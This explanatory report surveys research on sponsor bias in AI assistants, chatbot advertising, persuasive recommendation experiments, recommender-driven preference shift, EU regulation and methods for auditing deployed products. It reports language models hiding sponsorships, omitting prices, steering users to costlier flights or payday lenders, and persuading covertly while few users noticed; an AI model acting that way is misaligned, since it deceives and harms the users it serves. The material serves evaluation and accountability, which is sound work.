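| The reply mentions a sponsored flight | Leaves out that it is sponsored | Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, GPT-5.1 89% |
| The sponsored flight has a drawback, its price | Leaves out the price | Qwen 3 Next 24% |
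| The model can solve the maths problem itself | Also promotes a sponsored study service | Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, GPT-5.1 none |
| The sponsors are payday lenders | Suggests one to the user | GPT-5.1 71%, Claude 4.5 Opus 0 to 1% |

In the first scenario, 18 of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The paper's best-known figure for the second scenario, 94 per cent for GPT-5.1, is the model's rate with reasoning switched on and a poorer user. Its average over all settings was 88 per cent. The next three rows count only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, so Qwen 3 Next's 24 per cent rate of hiding the price is a share of those replies rather than of all its conversations.

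No model does well in every row. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the most resistant to sponsors when recommending flights and almost never suggested a payday lender, but it hardly ever disclosed a sponsorship. A single score for sponsor bias would hide these differences. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight in the second scenario, so fact-checking the replies would not have caught the missing sponsorship disclosures.

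The tendency to steer well-off users more often was especially strong in Gemini 3 Pro. It recommended the sponsored flight to 74 per cent of well-off users and to far fewer poorer users, though the paper gives both 0 and 27 per cent for the poorer group. Across the models, reasoning widened the gap between the two groups, raising the rate for well-off users by 17.5 percentage points and lowering it for poorer users by 9, though the decrease was not statistically significant.

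Some of the gap between the two groups may come from the purpose of the trip, which differed along with wealth. The well-off travellers were going to a concert, a retreat or a holiday, while the poorer ones had a family emergency or trouble with a landlord. A follow-up experiment gave the user's wealth as a sum of money, and most models still responded to it. When a user could afford only the cheaper flight, models recommended the more expensive one 21 per cent of the time on average.

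When the operator added an instruction to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended sponsored products less often, but in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini the instruction often raised the rate of sponsored recommendations above 90 per cent.

The researchers wrote the sponsor instructions rather than taking them from a live product, so an operator that never mentions sponsors to its model might see none of this behaviour. In the experiments, though, one polite sentence in a prompt was enough to produce it in most of the models.

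### A replication, and a way out for users

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten openly available models, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from the original study. They report that the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time and the two OpenAI models 53 per cent. The main finding therefore holds for a mostly different set of models.

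The exact rates are less reliable, because they depended on which language model graded the replies. For the same 1,000 replies, the sponsored rate was 47 per cent with GPT-4o as the grader, 65 per cent with an open OpenAI model and 71 per cent with GPT-4o mini. It therefore makes little sense to compare rates from two studies that used different graders.

The replication also tested whether commission matters by giving GPT-3.5 the user's wealth and a commission rate of 1, 10 or 20 per cent. Raising the commission moved the rate by 7 points at most, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 moved it by about 80. Under the simple score, a larger commission should have tipped many more decisions, because for a $1,350 flight against a $600 one, w would have to exceed about 56 at a commission of 1 per cent but only 2.8 at 20 per cent.

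Wu and colleagues allow for this by adding a fixed tendency to their own formula:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (pᵤ − pₛ)/W + γ × r × pₛ)

Here pₛ and pᵤ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, W is the user's wealth, r is the commission rate, and σ converts any number into a probability. The β term covers the cost to the user relative to wealth, and the γ term covers the operator's commission. α is the pull towards the sponsor regardless of the amounts of money involved. That pull was strong in most models, while the effect of commission was weak or inconsistent. So w is a useful measure of how much a recommendation costs the user, but these models mostly react to being told that somebody is a sponsor and don't seem to weigh the user's cost against the operator's commission.

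The α of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 in Maier and colleagues' replication is probably not comparable to the original 0.86, although they present the two as a close match. The original values all lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities, whereas the 0.81 is the value before σ is applied and corresponds to a probability of about 0.69.

The study's payday-loan result may also overstate how often the models promoted these loans. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mentioned a payday loan or lender in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The software searched for names and phrases such as "payday loan", so it would count a reply that warned against payday loans as promotion. The researchers read 30 replies and estimated that the overcount was below 2 per cent, but even if they found no errors in a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be nearly 10 per cent.

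Users can reduce sponsored recommendations by asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. This request cut the rate from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent in the open models, and to zero in the other two. The paper's title credits the table, but asking for the cheapest flight without a table also cut the rate, to 2.4 per cent. Users who care about comfort as well as price can't delegate the choice so easily. The method also works only if the search results include the cheap flight, and in a real product the operator decides what the search returns.

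### Do people notice?

A model's recommendations of sponsors matter only if people follow them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* with 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles and expected to receive it. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so on average the sponsored books were no better or worse than the rest.

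One group used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books to the top. The others talked to an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the assistant showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally. The other three had instructions to persuade people to take the sponsored books.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
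|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. Only 22.3 per cent of those who talked to the openly persuasive assistant reported any bias.

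Switching from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself. The instruction to persuade accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the five models did not differ significantly. The assistants seldom invented facts. They praised the sponsored books at length, tailored the pitch to the reader, and gave the other books short, flat descriptions or added caveats. Conversations with more caveats about the alternatives were more likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book, but this is only a correlation because the researchers didn't vary the caveats.

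An assistant that hid its aim was less successful, mostly because it had to tone down these techniques. It still steered far more people than neutral descriptions did, and fewer than 15 per cent of them noticed any bias. Hidden persuasion best fits the account of manipulation as hidden influence. It was also less profitable than open persuasion, so an operator that only counted sales might not choose it.

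After picking a book, participants could swap it for $1. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion produced real conviction. But well over half took the dollar, so most probably didn't care much which book they had chosen, and people who don't care are easy to steer. The effect could be smaller for a flight or a loan. It could also be larger where buyers know less and rely more on advice.

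After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their sponsored book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive assistant and by about 1 point in the search group. Some people evidently objected to how they had been led to the book, but most who had chosen to keep it before the disclosure still kept it.

### Labels inform more than they protect

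In the book experiment, the label and warning helped people recognise promotion but did much less to change what they chose. The detection score rose from 17.9 to 35.1 per cent, while sponsored choices fell from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent. That fall was not statistically significant, but labels may still affect choices, because the published standard errors are consistent with a true change anywhere from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The labelled version also ran two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants.

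People who could see the word "Sponsored" scored only 35 per cent, perhaps because the survey asked whether the system had been biased, and some saw the label without thinking of it as bias. The label also didn't reduce the sales talk. Assistants wrote about 65 more words on a sponsored book than on another one, with or without the label. A reader who knows that someone paid for a recommendation still can't tell how a fair description of the alternatives would have read.

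In an earlier experiment, *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its ordinary answers. It inferred a user's interests and personality from her messages and picked a product to match the topic. If she asked for help planning a trip, for example, it might include a particular travel brand in the itinerary. The 179 participants used a version with no advertisements, one with unlabelled advertisements or one with disclosed advertisements.

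Even with the disclosure, 49.15 per cent of participants noticed no advertisements. Some noticed that products kept appearing but didn't think of them as advertising. Participants rated replies with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than replies with none, and the disclosure made the chatbot seem less trustworthy. After learning about the advertisements, people called the chatbot manipulative and intrusive.

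An operator that followed its satisfaction ratings would therefore drop the label. Few participants clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about its advertisements instead, so Tang and colleagues suggest building the explanation and the controls into the conversation. The chatbot would then have to answer such questions truthfully, which evaluators would also need to test.

### How assistants carry advertising now

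ChatGPT's advertisements appear below the answer and outside its text, unlike those in both experiments. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) confirms that they still run only on the Free and Go plans. At launch, only signed-in adults were eligible to see them, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*. Developers who use the API see none, as *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes, so API tests cannot assess the advertisements.

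Advertisers pay for views or clicks. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the sale as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In a plain second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid, but here a relevant advertisement can beat a higher bid for an irrelevant one. Relevance depends mainly on the conversation and, with personalisation on, on past chats and memories. OpenAI maintains that advertisers don't receive the conversations. Users can dismiss an advertisement or ask why they are seeing it, though The Tech Portal's *OpenAI to invite more advertisers, expand ChatGPT ads* (2026) lists these controls as plans.

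When it extended the pilot beyond the United States, OpenAI (2026) repeated its promise that answers would stay "independent and unbiased". The advertisements originally appeared in a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label. By October they had no box and a small label off to one side, according to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*, while OpenAI still said that nobody should have to guess what is an advertisement. If half of Tang's participants could miss a disclosure, a smaller label is unlikely to help.

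In May, Digiday's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT ads a visual upgrade* reported that a limited group of advertisers could target ChatGPT ads at their existing customers or exclude them. It also reported that OpenAI was developing a way to optimise campaigns for outcomes instead of views and clicks. That would make OpenAI's income more like a commission, because an ad would be worth more when it led to a sale.

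*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* describes the different choices other companies had made as of May 2026, based on those companies' own statements. Google showed ads by default in AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, and drew the ads from existing search and shopping campaigns. Microsoft sold ads in Copilot and kept them separate from the response. Perplexity let people buy products directly from product cards. Anthropic promised that Claude would not show sponsored links beside conversations, let advertisers influence its answers or include product placements the user hadn't asked for. Google said in January that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*).

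*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an outside study published by Emma Lurie and three colleagues in August 2026, recorded the advertisements shown to 91 simulated accounts. Accounts representing lower-income people were more likely to see advertisements, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. In the flight experiments, models steered richer users more often, but those models were choosing what to recommend, whereas the ChatGPT advertisements were selected by auction.

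According to *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), the audit also found that the advertisements appeared below the response and separate from its text. In November, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues knew of no other audit of advertising in a deployed chatbot. The finding about placement supports OpenAI's account of where advertisements go, but no one can tell from an advertisement's place on the screen whether the advertising business has influenced the answer above it.

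### Paid results from outside tools

A promise about an operator's own advertisements may not cover content from outside tools. Many assistants can call other companies' services through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A shopping service might return ten heaters, three of them with links that earn the service a commission. The model receives all ten as text and writes its answer from them.

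Pouryousef and colleagues contacted 101,363 open MCP services and found evidence of advertising in 579, or 0.57 per cent. Of these, 226 returned advertisements in response to harmless queries. Advertising is therefore rare among public services, but the count excludes services that require a login and doesn't show how many people use each service.

Of the 6,499 advertisements, only 9.3 per cent carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2 per cent had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason the advertisement was selected. About two thirds of the links obscured their destination. When the researchers changed a query from general interest to an intention to buy, the services often returned different paid links, but the labelling stayed the same.

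Even a clear label reaches the user only if the model repeats it, and in the flight experiments most models often left sponsorship out. An assistant could therefore pass on a paid recommendation without its operator knowing, even if that operator sells no advertising. The proposed remedy is a standard tag on every paid item, which the app would display whatever the model wrote. Disclosure would then no longer depend on the model, though the services would still have to declare their advertisements honestly.

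### Evidence for separation

Operators have a reasonable case for keeping advertisements and answers apart. Advertising pays for free and low-cost access, which OpenAI gives as its reason for running ads, and people who learn that a sponsor paid to influence one answer may stop trusting the others. If the model never receives any information about sponsors, it cannot favour them, so w is zero by design. The book experiment offers some support for this separation. Putting sponsored books first changed few choices when the assistant described every book neutrally, but persuasive text changed many.

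Critics reply that users have to take all of this on trust. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that labelling an advertisement doesn't help people who can't examine how the company trained the model that wrote the answer. Advertising's influence on training is harder to rule out. OpenAI chose between versions of GPT-4o partly by how often users came back. If it also compared versions by advertising income, it could choose one that turned more conversations towards shopping, even though the model had never received an advertisement. There is no public evidence that OpenAI uses advertising income this way.

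Separation really consists of several claims, and different evidence would confirm each.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives nothing about sponsors | Complete model inputs from randomly chosen live conversations | Operator |
| Advertising income plays no part in training or in choosing versions | Reward definitions, and the measures used in release decisions | Operator |
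| Answers do not depend on who is advertising | Paired tests with the sponsor removed, including small price gaps | Operator, and outsiders in part |
| Advertisers do not receive conversations | An inspection of what leaves the advertising system | Operator |

An outsider could compare answers on the Free and Plus plans, but the plans can differ in model and memory as well as advertising, so a difference in answers would have several possible causes. Even if the answers did not differ, training might have built the same bias into both. The strongest evidence would come from an independent auditor who had access to the operator's records, published the method, and repeated the audit when the ad formats changed.

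OpenAI is already testing one such change. It has said that it is exploring "more native" ways for businesses to deal with users in ChatGPT, and it began trials of business-sponsored agents in September. If a sponsor's agent answers the user's questions itself, there is no independent answer to keep separate from the advertisement. The user then has only the label to rely on, and labels helped the people choosing books least in this setting.

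## Recommenders and the ordering of what people see

Each participant in the book experiment picked one book in one session, but a video or social media feed orders items for the same person every day, and her reactions this week affect what it shows her next week. A feed may contain no replies to grade, and checking each video or post separately isn't enough. Li and colleagues point out that every post can be permissible while the feed keeps showing someone a narrow range of views or prompting her to compare herself with others.

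### How a feed gets its order

A typical recommender works in four stages:

1. Candidates: fast software narrows millions of items down to perhaps a thousand, drawn from accounts the user follows, items that similar users liked and whatever is popular.
2. Predictions: a model estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate in various ways.
3. Score: the software multiplies each prediction by a weight that the operator has chosen, and adds up the results.
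4. Re-ranking: further rules adjust the list, for instance to separate posts from the same account or to insert paid items.

In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten types of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

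Suppose the woman with the freezing flat opens a video app that uses only two predictions. One is the chance that she clicks on a video, and the other is the chance that she would call it worth her time if asked:

score = w × P(click) + P(worth her time)

| Video | P(click) | P(worth her time) | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is your heater about to kill you?" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
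| "How to bleed a radiator" | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

At w = 1 the radiator video comes first, and at w = 2 the alarming one does. The order switches at w = 0.30 ÷ 0.18, or about 1.67. The videos, the model and its predictions are the same in both cases, so an evaluator who tested only the model would find the same prediction accuracy at either weight.

A content check would probably pass both videos, since a warning about heaters can be accurate and useful. But the recommender uses the same weight to order every other pair of videos. After a month at w = 2, her feed could be mostly alarming videos, and her clicks on them would become training data for the next predictions.

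### Why changing the user can pay

A recommender that has to predict clicks can improve by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls the second route "auto-induced distributional shift", meaning that an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. A news feed could do this by driving away moderate readers or by changing the interests of those who stay. Some shifts are welcome, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake.

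To test when an algorithm learns to exploit such shifts, Krueger and colleagues had a program guess two random numbers that each averaged zero. The best guess in any single round is zero for both, but guessing above 0.5 for one number removed all variation from the other in the next round. Such a guess adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round, so only a program that is also scored on later rounds can benefit from it.

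Ordinary training didn't exploit this. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained several programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The measure of success stayed the same, but programs often learned to distort their guesses. In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop made users' interests drift sooner, faster and further. The researchers had built the simulation to allow drift, so the result shows what selection can do but not how real readers respond. Moving the programs between different copies of the environment fixed the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

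An operator's A/B tests can act as an outer loop of optimization. If the operator trains a model on the next click but keeps whichever version retains the most users after a month, it selects for long-term effects that the training did not account for.

### Measuring a shift in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, made it possible to measure how a recommender changes a user's preferences. They represent her preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the item she chooses as another list, xₜ. The item's value to her is uₜᵀxₜ, calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. A policy π is the rule that selects what to show her next. The preference shift induced by π is the sequence of preferences u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on that she has while π selects what she sees.

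Any policy will induce some shift, so the researchers compare the path with a baseline that they are willing to treat as safe:

D = Σₜ E[xₜᵀuₜ(π) − xₜᵀuₜ(safe)]

D adds up how much more she values the items she chose under the policy than she would have with the baseline preferences. E stands for the expected value, which is needed because her choices are partly random.

Suppose the entries stand for practical and alarming videos. The woman's preferences start at (0.8, 0.2) and are at (0.3, 0.9) after three months of the feed. With randomly chosen videos, they would have ended up at (0.6, 0.5). She now picks an alarming video, (0, 1), which is worth 0.9 to her. Under her original preferences it would have been worth 0.2, a gap of 0.7. Under the preferences she would have had with the random feed, it would have been worth 0.5, a gap of 0.4. If the operator had promised to keep the gap below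 0.5, whether it had kept that promise would depend on which baseline was used.

The 2022 paper measures shifts against two baselines, users' initial preferences and a random feed, and both have problems. Using initial preferences makes every change suspect, and a recommender trained to minimise the distance from them would be optimised to keep people's tastes from changing. The random feed is meant to approximate life without a recommender. The ideal baseline would be a user who could take in everything available, but nobody can observe such a person. A random feed also isn't neutral, because it reflects what creators upload, and creators may already be making what earlier rankings rewarded. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so a large distance is a reason to investigate rather than proof of manipulation.

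Tests of the method on simulated users compared three recommenders. One maximised only the immediate response, another maximised engagement over time, and the third was also rewarded for items that users would have valued under either baseline.

| Preferences used to value the chosen items | Immediate response | Engagement over time | Over time, with credit for baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
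| Those she started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those she would have had with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement scored best on the usual measure, but its users ended up choosing things that had no value by their original standards. The short-term recommender also shifted users' preferences, but less. Giving credit for the baselines reduced engagement by 30 per cent compared with the long-term recommender. The paper describes this loss as slight, though an operator might not consider it so.

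The researchers chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and real preferences are harder to model than simulated ones. Their method can estimate preference shifts before release, using past records of what people saw and chose. In the simulation, it ranked the recommenders correctly. With real users, an operator could check only whether it predicted behaviour, because nobody can observe preferences directly.

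### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with users' own ratings of the tweets. In February 2023, 806 US users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each user's algorithmic feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in mixed order.

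The algorithm selected tweets that were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations and more hostile to the reader's political opponents by 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The selected tweets also made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm on, so time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted from political content.

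The team also re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by these answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common. An exploratory variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem. Asking people what they want is a useful check on an engagement metric, but ranking by their answers can make a feed more one-sided.

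The study recorded reactions to single tweets at one point in time, so it can't show whether the feed had a lasting effect on anyone's attitudes. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign, used a browser extension to re-rank their feeds without X's cooperation, and measured their attitudes afterwards. They published the experiment in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail.

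A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four of them. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved flagged posts down for some participants and added extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged order.

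Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Moving hostile posts down made these feelings 2.11 degrees warmer than in the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and adding hostile posts made them 2.48 degrees cooler (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term trend in the United States. Both intervals come close to zero, so the effects may have been smaller than these estimates. They may also have been short-lived, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment. Anger and sadness changed while people were using the feed, but not significantly in the final survey.

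The group shown fewer hostile posts provides better evidence about the effect of order, because the extension only moved posts further down the feed. Northeastern University quotes one of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, as saying they removed nothing. The other group saw posts taken from other participants' feeds, which changed the content as well as the order. Across the study, 74.2 per cent of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience.

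Neither change significantly affected time on X, likes or reposts. Operators might therefore be able to demote hostile posts without losing much engagement, though a larger study could find a small loss. The result also weakens the argument that hostility in particular is profitable. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

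### Switching the algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The assignment switched some participants to a different feed and kept the others on the one they already used. The algorithmic feed reordered posts and added some from accounts that people didn't follow.

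Among about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, turning on the algorithm shifted views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, those switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Among the roughly 3,760 people who already used the algorithm, turning it off had no significant effect on political views. Neither change significantly affected party identification or hostility between the parties.

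The accounts people followed may explain the difference. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people newly exposed to it began following more conservative activists. Posts from those accounts kept appearing even when the feed was chronological. The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The overall shift seems to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats.

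This result may explain earlier null findings. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Like half of the X experiment, the Meta study tested what happens when existing users leave the algorithm, so it could have missed changes that the algorithm had already caused. Alternatively, Meta's feeds may have had little political effect, as studies of YouTube and Google search found little evidence that those services trap people in one-sided content.

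The chronological feed is a weaker baseline than it looks, because an algorithm may have influenced whom a long-standing user follows. New accounts avoid this problem, but researchers would have to track their owners for months.

These experiments show that feeds can influence people, though the average effects are mostly small. Participants disliked the political tweets chosen for them, which is some evidence that the ranking worked against their considered wishes. But the experiments do not establish manipulation. None showed that a platform promoted posts because they changed people's political views, or that people objected to their new views after learning how they had acquired them.

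### When a language model ranks or explains

A recommender can use a language model to label items, order them, or write the reason shown beside them, and each job needs a different test.

The X extension used a model to label posts. An evaluator can check the labels against human judgements, but accurate labels don't make a product harmless. Piccardi and colleagues, for example, used the same labels to show some people fewer hostile posts and others more.

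If the model orders the list itself, there may be no ranking weights to inspect. Suppose a shop asks a model to pick the best three heaters out of forty. A tester can shuffle the forty, change one detail, such as a brand name, and check whether the model still picks the same three.

The reason given for a recommendation may also be plausible but wrong. An app might show the woman a heater video with the explanation "because you like home repairs" when the video ranked first for its predicted clicks, a score that the model writing the explanation may never have received. A tester could check the explanation by removing the repair videos from a copy of the account's history. If the heater video still ranks first, the explanation was at best incomplete.

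Li and colleagues hypothesize that generated text could strengthen a feed's influence, because the system can supply new reasons after each reaction instead of just choosing among existing items. The book experiment gives this some support, since persuasive descriptions changed far more choices than position did, but it covered a single purchase. None of the feed experiments tested explanations over weeks of use.

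### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms whatever kind of model they use. Article 27 requires online platforms, except small companies, to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some criteria count more than others. Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but it doesn't apply to practices already covered by EU consumer or data protection law.

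Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU on average, once the European Commission has designated them, have further duties:

- Under Article 34, they must assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment has to consider how their recommenders affect matters such as elections, minors and mental well-being.
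- Under Article 35, they must take reasonable measures against the risks they find, which can include testing and changing the recommender.
- Under Article 37, they must pay for an independent audit every year.
- Under Article 38, they must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The law also gives approved researchers a route to platform data.

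These duties cover much of what a test of model replies leaves out, but they have gaps. The video app could truthfully state that it considers clicks and user satisfaction whether w = 1 or w = 2, because Article 27 does not require it to publish the weights. The option without profiling lets users leave a personalised feed, but the X experiment suggests that leaving may not undo earlier effects. The Act also sets no general limit on how far a feed may shift someone's preferences and prescribes no baseline for measuring the shift.

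### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury considered Instagram and YouTube as designed products. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or K.G.M., said that using them compulsively as a child had damaged her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, which they compared to the techniques of casino games, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*.

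The Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) records the jury's findings that Meta was negligent in the design or operation of Instagram, that its negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff, and that Meta knew or should have known the product was likely to be dangerous to minors. *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) records the same three findings about YouTube. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with the plaintiff on every question, Good Morning America reported.

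The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 per cent of it from Meta and 30 per cent from YouTube's owner, Google. It also found that the companies had acted with malice and added $3 million in punitive damages. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) describes the case as a move away from claims about content. Section 230, a US law, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but a claim about design doesn't require any single video or post to be unlawful.

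The verdict is weaker evidence about ranking. The jury judged the "design or operation" of each product, so its answers don't separate the effect of the recommender from that of autoplay or endless scrolling. The phrase "a substantial factor" also doesn't indicate how much of the harm came from the platforms. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) took the nine days of deliberation as a sign of how hard it is to apportion blame. Feed experiments can't show how much of one person's harm came from the platforms either, since an average effect near zero can include some people who were badly harmed.

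This was a bellwether trial, a test case that helps both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. The verdict doesn't bind the juries in those cases, and The Nation noted that its wider significance depends on whether it survives an appeal.

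## How to test the deployed product

Court cases like the one against Meta and YouTube come years after the design decisions they concern. Evaluators can test a product much earlier, and outsiders can do much of this testing without the operator's help. Each test needs a precise claim and comparisons that could prove it wrong.

Pip, an invented shopping companion, is a character that chats with users, remembers them and recommends things to buy. Its operator rents the model from a developer, sells a subscription and earns commission from some shops.

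### The procedure

1. State a claim that a test can settle, for example that Pip pressures users in at most 2 per cent of conversations in which they turn down a purchase or say goodbye. The evaluator decides beforehand what counts as pressure.
2. List the configuration: app version, date, country, plan, age class, memory setting and notification defaults. Write "unknown" for anything the operator hides, such as the system prompt.
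3. Map who gains from each thing a user might do.
4. Set up test accounts with realistic histories.
5. Run paired tests that change one factor and hold the rest constant.
6. Add long conversations, refusals and goodbyes.
7. Measure effects on people if the claim is about people.
8. Repeat the test after updates.
9. Report what the test left out.

Singapore AISI suggests two ways to set the threshold in the first step. Some failures are unacceptable however rarely they occur, so the operator has to fix and retest every instance. One example would be a character that threatens to hurt itself when the user leaves. For milder failures, the evaluator can compare the product with its previous version, with similar products or with people doing the same job. With Pip, the evaluator could compare how often it presses customers with how often shop assistants on commission do.

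The map in the third step shows where to look. For Pip, it might read:

| What the user does | How the operator gains or loses | Where pressure might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps chatting | Gains a more loyal subscriber | Goodbyes, notifications, streaks |
| Buys from a sponsored shop | Gains commission | Order of products, missing prices, invented shortages |
| Upgrades to the paid plan | Gains a subscription | Limits that cut in at an emotional moment |
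| Reveals more about herself | Gains data for recommendations | Personal questions the task doesn't need |
| Cancels | Loses income | Extra steps, last-minute offers, pleading |

### Walking through the app

Evaluators can check several rows of this table before analysing any replies. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) audited the interfaces of five companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. For each app, one researcher followed a script on a factory-reset phone. The researcher created an account and a character in the first round, then went through every free feature and setting in the second. In the third, the researcher bought in-app currency, subscribed, tried the paid features and went through the steps to cancel. The team also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours and recorded the notifications it sent.

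Two people independently annotated the recordings of the second and third rounds. Across the five apps, they found 87 cases where the interface misled the user or hid or delayed important information, and they disagreed about only four. HiWaifu, for example, played a full-screen video ad whenever the user opened a chat and suggested similar characters whenever she closed one. Rauh and colleagues also searched 13,984 app store reviews for the same behaviours, which is an easy way to check whether ordinary users encounter them.

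The count uses a definition of a dark pattern that doesn't consider the designer's intent, so it includes some cases that a stricter definition of manipulation would exclude. A walk-through by one tester can show that a pattern exists, but finding out how often it appears and which users get it requires many accounts.

### Accounts and histories

To compare apps with APIs, Wang and colleagues used five ChatGPT accounts and three each for Claude and Gemini. Accounts from the same company had the same plan and visible settings. The team spread repeated trials across the accounts and sent everything from one network. Spreading the trials matters because an operator may put individual accounts into A/B tests without telling anyone.

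Even careful matching may not produce a result. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to test whether consumer chatbots give different health advice to different users, using simulated users who differed in location, browsing context, beliefs and social circumstances. But they could not tell from the chatbots' interfaces which of these signals affected the answers, and they could not always reset sessions to a clean starting point. They published a description of these obstacles instead of a result.

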